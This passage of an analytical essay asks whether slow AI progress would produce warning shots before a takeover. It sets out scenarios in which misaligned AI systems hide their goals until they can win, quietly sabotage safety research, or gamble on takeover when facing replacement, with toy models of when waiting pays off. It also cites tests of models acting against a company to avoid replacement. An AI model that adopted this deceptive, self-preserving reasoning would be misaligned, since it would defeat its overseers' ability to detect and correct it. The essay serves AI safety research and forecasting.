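The crucial step is the third, which Kokotajlo stated as a condition and did not try to prove. Deception plausibly comes early, since hiding an intention is much easier than defeating everyone who would resist it. Judging the chances of a takeover may be harder, because a system would need to know what defences people have, including secret ones, and could not safely practise on the real world. But it might not need a precise estimate, since a system with almost no chance of winning only has to recognise that its chances are very low.

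Kokotajlo compared the situation to a mutiny. A captain may get no warning, even if he suspects his crew, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to take the ship. They wait until morale is low, enough of the crew dislike the captain, and enough of them know that others do too. These conditions can develop gradually, and the captain may discover that he has lost control only when the crew acts.

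A mutiny can also fail early, because mutineers have to recruit each other and anyone they approach might tell the captain. AI systems that were near-copies of each other might have less need to recruit, so homogeneity would strengthen Kokotajlo's argument. Systems with different goals would run the same risk of exposure as the mutineers.

Carlsmith makes a similar point in a footnote to his 2021 report, although he also expects weaker systems to be easier to catch. He writes that if AI systems learn early to judge whether an attempt to gain power will succeed, the period of widespread, open misbehaviour could be very short or might never happen. To want money, computing resources or freedom from oversight, a system must understand how these would help it. He suggests that this is closely related to understanding what happens to systems that overseers catch. A system may therefore learn the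 consequences of being caught soon after it learns the benefits of power, even if AI capability in general grows gradually.

Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour their overseers would detect, whether or not they are better aligned. Visible misbehaviour would then become rarer even if the problem remained unsolved, and developers might conclude that their fixes had worked, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were not intelligent enough. A deceptive system would have a reason to encourage both beliefs.

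### How much slower growth would help

An invented example shows when slower growth helps and when it doesn't. Suppose AI systems start seeking power in year 5.5, become good at judging their chances in year 6, and become able to take over in year 10. They make clumsy attempts to gain power until year 6, then wait until year 10.

If everything happens at one third of the speed, the same events come in years 16.5, 18 and 30, and clumsy attempts are possible for the year and a half between the first two. But if systems develop good judgement before they start seeking power, there are no clumsy attempts at any speed.

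The table also includes a case in which good judgement comes late. The last column applies the earlier table's average of one visible failure every ten months only to the clumsy stage.

| Case | Power-seeking begins | Good judgement | Able to win | Clumsy stage | Time spent hiding | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement soon after power-seeking | Year 5.5 | Year 6 | Year 10 | 6 months | 4 years | 55% |
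| Same order, three times slower | Year 16.5 | Year 18 | Year 30 | 18 months | 12 years | 17% |
| Judgement before power-seeking | Year 5.5 | Year 5 | Year 10 | None | 4.5 years | 100% |
| Same order, three times slower | Year 16.5 | Year 15 | Year 30 | None | 13.5 years | 100% |
| Judgement late | Year 5.5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | 3.5 years | 1 year | 1.5% |

Systems may go through a clumsy stage in which they seek power but cannot yet judge their chances of winning. Slower growth would lengthen that stage and make a warning much more likely, but it cannot create the stage. The claim that systems would hide "however slow the growth" is therefore strictly true only if they can judge their chances by the time they start seeking power. If they gain that ability slightly later, the speed of growth still matters a great deal.

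A jump from the year 5 level to the year 10 level would remove the clumsy stage even in the last row, but the example shows that people could get no warnings even without a jump.

Slower growth also gives systems longer to hide. If growth took 12 years instead of four, researchers would have more time to find a way of detecting hidden goals, but eight more years of apparently good behaviour could also make the public less worried.

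The example oversimplifies, because good judgement doesn't arrive on a particular date. A system might usually judge its chances well and still occasionally make a serious mistake. If many different systems are looking for an opportunity, the one that most overestimates its chances is the most likely to act first, and it may well fail. Similar systems would tend to overestimate their chances together, so they might make a joint attempt too early. Its failure would be a very strong warning if people survived the attempt and kept control.

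### Reasons to expect visible deception anyway

Shah's main reply compared AI systems to people, who deceive each other even though they can't take over the world. An AI system might similarly trick a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money and use it for something else.

Kokotajlo answered that the chief executive would try to recover the money or undo whatever the system had done with it. At the least, the company would shut the system down, which would end its progress towards its goals. A system that could foresee this would usually do better to wait.

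He allowed for some exceptions. The system might spend the money on lobbying for legal rights for AI, so that the company could no longer shut it down, or on running a copy of itself in North Korea. It might also have a short-term goal it could achieve before anyone noticed. Kokotajlo found such cases somewhat plausible, while Shah thought people should expect them unless there was a jump in capabilities.

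The argument that systems would hide is much weaker for systems with short-term goals. A system that cares only about what happens by Friday has no reason to avoid being shut down on Saturday, or to wait ten years for a chance to take over the world. Carlsmith's own account of why systems might deceive people to gain influence applies to systems with suitably long-term objectives.

It isn't clear how long AI systems will have only short-term goals, if that is all they have now. Companies want AI that can manage long projects, which requires planning well ahead, although a system could do that for an employer without having long-term goals of its own. The way developers correct misbehaviour could matter too. Suppose the AI running a factory and the AI auditing it consider hiding safety violations. If they look only a few months ahead, they may do it, and people may eventually find out. Penalising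 them might teach them to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people discover within a few months. Systems that looked further ahead from the start might see that discovery was likely and never hide the violations.

Shah also doubted that the systems would be alike in the way Hubinger's argument required. He expected them to use similar algorithms but to differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular job, and he thought alignment would depend significantly on it. Hubinger thought that once a system was general enough, fine-tuning would mostly determine which task it did and leave its underlying goals unchanged.

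Later evidence gives Shah some support. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to write flawed code and found that the models also declared themselves to be Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. So fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. However, the training examples were bad, and ordinary fine-tuning may have a much smaller effect. The change was also visible in the models' behaviour, so the experiment is little evidence of whether fine-tuning would alter the goals of a system that was hiding them.

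Even systems that are misaligned in the same way might not cooperate. Shah pointed out that people are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate, and that identical systems can come into conflict if their goals are selfish. Hubinger expected AI systems to be much more alike than people. He thought similar training would tend to produce similar misaligned goals, because it would favour the same simple substitutes for what the developers wanted. Shah, however, pointed to how differently developers had trained GPT-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold.

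History can support either side on whether AI systems will be alike, depending on the comparison. One participant in the discussion noted that fighter planes from the same period tend to look alike. Almost all were biplanes in the First World War, and in the Second they were monoplanes mostly covered in metal. But vehicles in general vary enormously, and the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because its scientists weren't sure which would work better. If AI develops into many specialised systems with different training, any one of them could fail visibly and make people suspicious of the others.

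### What Shah and Kokotajlo still disagreed about

Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover, but he did not think this was very relevant to predicting the future. He still expected people to discover smaller deceptions and rejected Hubinger's view that there would probably be no warning shot for deception.

Shah's position on smaller deceptions is more convincing than Hubinger's. Expecting no smaller deceptions means assuming that nearly all misaligned systems will have long-term goals, judge their chances well and avoid mistakes that would expose them. It is much easier to believe that a system will refrain from one enormous gamble, because it could lose everything if it failed.

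Kokotajlo thought that seeing a failed takeover would make a successful one much easier to prevent, so the absence of a failed attempt would matter a great deal. He agreed that there would probably be some weak warning shots, such as a customer service bot that willingly let people scam it, a possibility he and Shah had discussed. But he expected these to prompt only moderately more caution, and he didn't think this would change the overall picture much.

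Shah still expected much more caution in response to weak warnings than Kokotajlo did, so by this point they disagreed more about how people would react than about what AI systems would do. If Kokotajlo was right, people could see many small deceptions and still be unprepared for a system that had waited until it could win.

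## Why no signal may be accepted as an alarm at any speed

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Kokotajlo about how people would react to warnings. In his 2017 article, he claimed that people will accept no alarm short of AGI itself. This claim is mainly about how people behave, so it could be true even if AI improved slowly and weak systems failed publicly.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and expected to learn from some future event when to start. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Yudkowsky suspected that anyone content to wait, without even a rough schedule of what to do and when, was procrastinating.

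### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence about people is an experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room while what looked like smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of the eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

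The result for the groups of three is a percentage of groups, while the other two figures are percentages of individuals. If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, whatever the others did, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. That is about the rate expected if each student's chance had fallen to 15%, so ordinary companions discouraged people almost as much as the actors did. The difference is too large to be due to luck, even though eight groups is a small sample.

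Yudkowsky thinks people in this situation hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they believe it is because they are unsure whether there is a fire. He argues that if doubt were holding them back, they would hesitate even more when a fire alarm rang, since an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

Practice may also explain why people respond to alarms but not to a little smoke, since schools drill children to leave when an alarm sounds and hardly anyone practises responding to smoke. Grace points out that Latané and Darley themselves favoured a slightly different account, in which people see that others are calm and conclude that the smoke is probably harmless. The difference matters for AI because a sufficiently clear warning shot could provide the better evidence needed by people who have misread the situation, whereas people who are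 embarrassed need permission to act on what they already suspect.

The experiment may also be a poor guide to how people behave in serious danger. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) noted that most bystander research had staged emergencies that were neither dangerous nor violent, and suspected that the bystander effect might not hold in dangerous ones.

### Why experts may not see AGI coming

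An alarm could sound only after someone recognised that AGI was close, and Yudkowsky thinks even leading experts are bad at this. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who say a technology is fifty years away mostly mean that they can't yet see how to build it, which is as true two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it. He doesn't claim that they are always wrong, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was. If experts were equally likely to make this forecast at either time, nobody could use it to judge how long was left. But two famous mistakes can't show that they are, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the forecasts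 that turned out to be right.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why AI researchers might make this mistake. First, the best-informed project determines when a breakthrough happens, while most researchers judge from their own, more ordinary knowledge. Second, they judge by how hard their work is with current tools. He estimated in 2017 that a single computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

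At one conference Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI would not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but only two answered. They suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a system needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then between 50% and 60%, and within months a system scored about 70%. That was still below 80%, but Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had little basis for its confidence about the distant future. This doesn't quite follow, because a person can have good reasons to think AGI is far away without knowing which smaller feats will come first.

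A survey by Grace and several colleagues gives him stronger evidence. They asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply within 121 years. For a random subset asked about every *task*, the figure was 44 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 121-year group had first answered questions about several particular occupations, including one they expected machines to take over especially late, and this may have made their answers later. Even so, a gap of 77 years suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

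### Why any sign is open to argument

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be signs of approaching AGI, but he denies that people will agree on what any of them means. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a computer could win at chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, which used fairly general methods to master the board game Go. He thought that, across a thousand Earths with similar histories, such a victory might usually happen about ten years before AGI, but nobody could know this from only one Earth.

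The first impressive feats are especially likely to mislead people, because AI will tend to master first the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose researchers name ten tasks that they think require AGI, and each has an independent 30% chance of having a shortcut. There is then a 97% chance that at least one does. That task will probably be among the first that AI masters, so a sceptic who dismisses the first success will usually be right. This makes it easier to dismiss the next success too, even if it is real evidence.

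Yudkowsky also looked at what leading researchers had said would convince them: seeing for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or finding an AI impressively intelligent in a way that still seemed magical, such as in conversation. He thought the last would mean that AGI had already arrived. Chatbots have made that doubtful, since many people find them intelligent in conversation but don't consider them AGI. But chatbots also support his broader claim, because people still disagree even though an ability that once seemed a decisive sign has appeared.

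Individuals sometimes decide that they have seen enough to raise an alarm. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer who first considered sounding a "personal fire alarm" more than three years earlier feels ready to do it. The reasons include instructions to stop writing code by hand, a frontier model whose dangerous abilities prevented a full release, and another model that broke out of its test environment and hacked a competent organisation. These reasons convinced one engineer, but another could consider them and decide to wait.

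### How much of this depends on speed

Yudkowsky's argument about tools depends on how fast AI improves. If the tools improved a tenth as fast, present difficulties would be a useful guide for much longer. He also expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, which is more plausible if the last steps are quick. With slow growth, people would live for years alongside systems that were close to AGI, and those systems' abilities would be harder to deny. Yudkowsky also gave considerable weight to the possibility that outsiders would see little until a secret project succeeded, just as most of the world learned about atomic weapons from Hiroshima. That requires either a sudden jump in capability or a developer able to hide steady progress.

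Embarrassment and disagreement over evidence can stop people from accepting a signal as an alarm, however fast AI capabilities grow. Yudkowsky describes another obstacle, which he calls the law of continued failure: an institution that has ignored an obvious problem will probably mishandle the next incident too. His example is a country that lets people use a nine-digit number as the password for all their bank accounts. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, he doesn't expect the country to fix the system, because a country competent enough to fix it would not have built it that way.

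NASA looks like an exception. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, its engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* says NASA was already close to having a working rocket, so one serious mistake was enough to correct it. AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong. On this view, the law applies to organisations that are far from competent, and slow growth would help only if it gave AI developers time to become more like NASA.

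### Covid as a practice run

Soares tested this pessimism against Covid in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to improve how governments handled biological risks, as practice for AI. One possible goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. The pandemic had just cost trillions of dollars and, by Soares's count, killed tens of millions of people. By 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

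Soares expects AI to be much harder to restrict than risky biological research. Governments fund many biological laboratories, so they could stop funding the riskiest work, and he thinks only a handful of researchers really want to do it. AI companies have very strong commercial reasons to keep going, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.

Covid is an imperfect test because nobody knows whether the virus came from a laboratory. A government that doubted a laboratory origin could reasonably see the pandemic as a warning about something else, such as slow vaccine production. If Anyone Builds It answers this well by arguing that even a small chance that careless research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments, which have produced little benefit. But it also notes that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to end public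 funding for gain-of-function research. There was still almost no international coordination, and the issue had become more politicised. So Covid did prompt some response, but it took about five years and was largely limited to one country.

People replying to Soares pointed out that this was only one example. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, prepared for the Y2K computer bug before it had done serious damage, and set up systems to track asteroids. One person who worked on biological risk in Britain during the pandemic found it easy to influence policy there. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have, and nothing in the response to Covid suggested that they would.

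The seriousness of this objection depends on what governments need to do. Soares considered the possibility that AI would go well with only modest help from them, but admitted he didn't really understand why anyone believed it. He had more sympathy for the idea that the advisers who cared about these risks were still too junior in 2021 and would have more influence twenty years later.

Slow growth would help those advisers, however ambiguous the warnings were. Another reply explained that activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way. Its example was an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, which helped to win a law allowing Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, to negotiate drug prices. If powerful AI arrives two years after the first persuasive warning, a campaign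 that long will be too late.

### Old news and the wrong culprit

Around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that models have since done both in tests, and the general reaction was indifference. This was partly because they did so only some of the time and in contrived situations, where they might have been playing a role. When a later model tries a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and a more competent attempt after that will be "an old story".

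Gradual growth might therefore not bring gradually worsening disasters. In a comparison from the same page, primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. Likewise, a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might do nothing that seriously frightened anyone. Harm can stay low as ability rises, then increase suddenly once a system can defeat the people trying to stop it.

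*If Anyone Builds It* also predicts that any clear disaster will come from a relatively weak system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive. People might then draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent AI would have noticed the trick.

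People might not realise that AI was responsible. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have made up their minds or lost interest, and some start debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

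This scenario is invented, and a real investigation might be quicker and more convincing. A response can also be useful even if it is poorly aimed. If Anyone Builds It notes that after the September 11 attacks the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence. A limit on all very large training runs, for example, would slow development of the most dangerous systems even if a weak system had prompted it. But someone would need to have the policy ready and the political support to pass it.

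Elmore draws the same lesson from her own experience. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she describes seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation and knowing immediately that AI would surpass human ability in her lifetime. She believes she reached that conclusion mostly because she had already spent years thinking about what such an event would mean. Millions of people without that preparation saw the same chatbot and did not reach the same conclusion.

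The essayist Gwern thinks the term "warning shot" hides this problem. In response to Sydney, the 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users, he argued that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event. If people say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot, but only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them, they haven't said what would change their minds.

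Gwern also pointed out that an early failure will usually look incompetent, or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. The company patches the fault, and people feel more confident because nobody was hurt. Engineers call a similar process "normalisation of deviance", in which workers repeatedly get away with a fault until they regard it as normal, and it eventually contributes to an accident.

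His complaint about circularity applies to definitions that require an event to raise concern, such as the one on the EA Forum's wiki, but not to Carlsmith's, under which a warning shot can convince nobody. Forecasts of warning shots are much easier to check when they use a definition like Carlsmith's, as long as nobody treats them as forecasts that people will respond.

### Do people need an alarm?

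Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people react too weakly to danger. But in *Beyond fire alarms*, she argues that people can become much more worried without any single event that makes worry acceptable. For example, someone asks whether anyone else smells something, another person thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this process but rarely stops it.

She doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing. A person alone got up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. A few films can't establish how most people behave, but they count against the idea that an alarm reliably frees a group from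 embarrassment.

Alarms can still help in other ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give nervous people something to point to besides their own feelings. In schools and offices, they signal that someone in authority expects people to leave. Most of these effects come in degrees, and Grace thinks some of them already exist for AI risk. For example, a worried person can cite surveys in which the median machine learning researcher gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

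Her historical examples also count against Yudkowsky. Several countries banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, after a 1976 report by the United States National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had worried about them first. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with a few scientists and led to a conference at Asilomar, although other scientists objected until the end. Even Hiroshima did not make people agree immediately about what to do, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

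Grace concedes that this gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. It needs time, and the examples don't show how well it would work if the danger grew within months. They do refute Yudkowsky if he meant that people wouldn't act without an alarm. His narrower prediction, that no sign of approaching AGI will be widely accepted in time, is still plausible.

### Building an alarm in advance

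People decided how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what everyone should do when it sounded. Grace suggests people could do the same for AI. She half-jokingly proposes that when developers reach GPT-7, sirens should sound from every building until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe.

Deciding in advance also makes caution less embarrassing. A person can say that the smoke doesn't worry them much, but that they will leave if the alarm goes off. They admit to very little fear and have a reason to leave later. Grace adds that someone who writes a rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, so distant officials may find it easier to require caution than people in the room do.

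In his article, Yudkowsky challenged anyone who proposes such an alarm to say what would set it off, how much time would be left, and which work should begin only then. He expected the next person to give a completely different answer. Governments or companies could agree on one answer, but they would have to do so while they still disagreed about the danger.

Relying on a single feat would also be unwise. In the example of ten tasks, an alarm that sounded after the first success would probably be false. Requiring five successes would reduce the chance that shortcuts explained them all to 15%, and requiring seven would reduce it to 1%. But requiring more successes would delay the alarm, and shortcuts may be less independent than this calculation assumes, since one new technique could solve several tasks at once.

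The trigger could also be a particular kind of misbehaviour, though cases that people could interpret in several ways are harder. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends planning for ambiguous events, which it considers a neglected part of AI safety. For instance, a government might agree beforehand that any escape by an AI from a secure environment would lead to an independent investigation, without first having to decide whether the system was misaligned. This is less than a fire alarm because it commits people only to finding out what happened, which would also make it easier to agree on.

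### Would slow growth help?

Slow growth gives people more time to notice a problem and more time to get used to it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the severity of AI incidents rises steadily from 0 to 100, at which point catastrophe becomes possible. In one version, people act when severity reaches 30. In the other, they act only when incidents are 30 points worse than what they have come to regard as normal, and their sense of what is normal catches up over about two years. If severity rises by *r* points a year, the gap after *t* years is

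*gap* = 2*r* × (1 − e^(−*t*/2))

| Time from first incidents to catastrophe | Warning time if people judge by severity | Warning time if people judge by change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 14 years | No alarm |
| 10 years | 7 years | No alarm |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 8 months | 8 months |

Slower growth always gives people more time if they judge by severity. People who judge only by change get the most time when growth takes between four and five years. Growth over ten or twenty years never alarms them, because the gap stays too small (at most about 20 points for ten years and 10 for twenty). Getting used to incidents hardly matters when growth takes a year, because people don't have time to do it.

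People probably react both to gradual build-up and to sudden changes. Concern about the ozone layer grew over years, which would not have happened if people reacted only to sudden changes. The muted response to models that lied or tried to escape in tests looks more like habituation, although some people may have found those tests unconvincing.

Even when capability grows smoothly, one accident can be far worse than anything before it, and millions of people can suddenly learn from a product what researchers have known for years. Slow growth allows more time for such a shock, so habituation is less of a problem than the table suggests. Habituation is most dangerous when each incident is only slightly worse than the last.

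Grace mentions that some people set a trigger in advance because they fear reacting like the mythical frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. In the model, a trigger would keep them judging by severity, so an alarm would sound even if growth took twenty years. A trigger would be much less useful if growth took one year, because the alarm would sound with only eight months left and people would have to rely on measures they had already prepared.

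## The case that warnings can come even when growth is fast

A year of very fast growth could still contain many visible failures, because millions of AI systems may be at work during it. If so, gradual growth helps produce warnings but isn't necessary for them. Most of the arguments for this view are convincing when capability rises smoothly over a few months, but much less so when it jumps.

### More systems, more chances to fail

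The number of failures depends on how much AI systems do and for how long. In the earlier example with one visible failure every ten months, three doublings that took a month each left a 74% chance of no warning. If ten times as many systems are running and failures rise in proportion, that chance drops to 5%.

Rare failures seem more likely to appear as a model is used more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely individual queries were to produce a given kind of bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or acting to gain power. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more queries, so they could use a small test to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many.

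Small tests can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something alarming once in ten million queries, a test with 100,000 queries has only a 1% chance of finding it, while a service that answers a billion queries will produce about a hundred cases.

Fast growth would probably involve a lot of AI activity, especially if AI systems were doing the research. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a company in March 2028 whose few remaining researchers coordinate large fleets of AI agents. Each agent is about ten times as productive as the people it replaced. A company like that could do years of ordinary work in a few months, and make the mistakes that come with that much work.

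But mistakes serve as warnings only if somebody notices them. If the agents do ten times as much and people still check the same number of actions, they will find no more failures than before, apart from those that do obvious damage. Most of the activity would also happen inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it. And developers can use forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues to fix rare failures before release, which improves safety but means the public sees fewer failures.

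Some failures may depend mainly on how far capability has advanced. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard that can lead to catastrophe, which it defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. "State hazard" builds up with every month an existing model stays in use. "Step hazard" comes from training a more capable model before anybody knows what it will be like, and it depends on the size of the step, however quickly developers take it.

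Smaller failures, too, plausibly come partly from the passage of time and partly from the doublings themselves. At seven months per doubling, one failure every ten months gives an average of 2.1 over the three doublings. Suppose half of these come from each source. At one month per doubling, the average from the passage of time shrinks to 0.15 and the average from the doublings stays at 1.05, so the chance of no warning is 30%. The even split is a guess, but almost any split gives a lower chance of no warning under fast growth than a model that counts only months.

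### Abilities that arrive at different times

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI about as smart as a very smart politician. It escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. That would presumably frighten everyone. According to the post, however, anything like this is unlikely, because the range of capability between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover is very narrow. A system in that range would probably realise it was there and wait. This objection is especially strong if growth is fast, since AI would pass through the range quickly.

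The range between being able to do frightening damage and being able to take over the world is narrow only if a single number can describe a system's capability. Language models are already excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easier. A system might write very effective malware but be bad at predicting how the police would trace payments. It could do frightening damage while still being far from able to take over the world.

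Such a system might also overestimate its abilities. Success at hacking could make it overconfident about moving money or manipulating officials, particularly if it had little experience of either in training. Uneven abilities therefore widen the range and make a system less likely to recognise that it is in that range.

Even if an AI system's intelligence rose suddenly, it might still face other obstacles to causing a catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks a fast AI catastrophe into a chain of six conditions. Besides intelligence, a system needs enough knowledge, enough control over the world, and the competence to do something catastrophic with them. Some steps in the chain could take minutes or a couple of weeks, while others could take months or years. For example, a system might become brilliant at biology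 in a week but still need months of laboratory results, and people could detect its attempts to get them.

Uneven abilities don't guarantee a warning. A system that is bad at robotics but very good at deception and at judging its chances would give none, and Kokotajlo worried that abilities would develop in this order. Faster growth also shortens the time between abilities. If hacking arrives a year before good judgement at one pace, it will arrive only two months before at six times that pace. Developers also have a commercial reason to improve whatever their systems do worst, which could narrow the gaps further.

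### The most overconfident system acts first

When oil companies bid for a field of uncertain size, the winner is often the company that overestimated it the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Something similar could happen if many AI systems each try to judge when they could take over. Even if most judge well, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overrates its chances.

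Suppose every system needs ten years of preparation, and the systems' estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The table gives the average time at which the first system acts, if each acts when it thinks it is ready. In the last column, 90% of the variance in the estimates comes from errors that all the systems share.

| Number of systems | First attempt, separate errors | First attempt, mostly shared errors |
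|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| 10 | Year 6.9 | Year 9.0 |
| 100 | Year 5.0 | Year 8.4 |
| 1,000 | Year 3.5 | Year 7.9 |

With a thousand independent systems, the first attempt comes more than six years too early and will very probably fail. If the systems are much alike, it comes only about two years too early, when it might succeed. A very cautious system might wait until it was almost certain of winning, so that even a premature attempt had a good chance. But such caution would defeat the argument only if nearly all the systems shared it.

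Fast growth creates a further problem, because an overconfident system produces a warning only if it acts before a competent one does, and it may run out of time. For example, an early system might need 20 years to prepare but estimate that it needs five. Two years later, developers release a much better system that needs two years and correctly estimates this. The better system acts in year 4 and wins while the early one is still preparing. If the better system had arrived in year 10, people would have seen the early one fail in year 5.

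Good safeguards can also change which attempts the public sees. If a company reliably stops clumsy attempts, the first one to get past its defences will come from a system capable of beating them. The company's record of blocked attempts could still be an excellent warning if the company shared it.

### Systems that expect to be replaced

Waiting makes sense only for a system that expects to be around later. As Shah pointed out, a system that is about to be replaced may gamble on a plan that will probably fail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same argument about an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation. A rival with different goals could also lead a system to take such a gamble, because whichever took over first could shut the other out.

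This reason to expect warnings could become *stronger* as growth gets faster, because developers would probably replace their systems more often. A simple model shows how. Let *p* be a system's present chance of a successful takeover. That chance grows at a rate *g* as the system gathers money and knowledge, while developers replace systems at an average rate *h*. If it plans to act at time *t*, its chance of surviving until then and succeeding is

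*p* × e^((*g* − *h*)*t*)

until its chance of success levels off. The system should wait if *g* is larger than *h* and act immediately if *h* is larger. If its chance of success doubles every year, it should wait only if it expects to last more than about 17 months on average. Surprisingly, *p* makes no difference to this decision. A system with a one-in-a-million chance has as much reason to act now as one with a 1% chance, if its prospects are only going to get worse.

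The model assumes that replacement is a total loss, which Hubinger doubted for very similar systems. If developers replace systems every six months on average, waiting is again the better choice when the successor has more than a 65% chance of having the same goals.

Redwood Research considers three ways in which a successor might serve an earlier misaligned system, and has doubts about all of them:

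- **The successor might have similar goals by default.** But the earlier system may care about itself in particular, and training could produce any of a wide range of goals that are compatible with good performance.
- **It might reward the earlier system for its help.** But the two cannot agree on terms beforehand, because one of them does not exist yet.
- **The earlier system might secretly shape its successor's training.** But its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better than they did while hiding its work.

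These doubts make replacement look like a serious threat to a misaligned system. But the system in Redwood Research's scenario never tries to take over, because it knows it has no reasonable chance against the company. Instead, it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. People never learn that it was misaligned. In December 2028 the company deploys its successor, which eventually leads to a takeover. Fear of replacement may therefore lead to quiet sabotage, which is much less useful as a warning than a failed revolt.

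There is some experimental evidence that the prospect of replacement affects how models behave. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which a model had access to a fictional company's emails and could discover from them that another AI agent with different goals was going to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. Models facing replacement or a conflict of goals proved capable of acting against the company's interests and human safety. However, a model that suspected the company was fictional might have been role-playing.

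### Failures that people bring about

Tests like Anthropic's can also provide warnings without an accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that developers could make an AI believe it will soon be replaced, to see whether it reveals malicious goals by trying to escape. It adds that they should do this extremely carefully and in a contained environment. Unlike an accident, a test doesn't need months of ordinary use. A company can run thousands of tests at once on each new model, so fast growth needn't reduce the number of failures researchers find.

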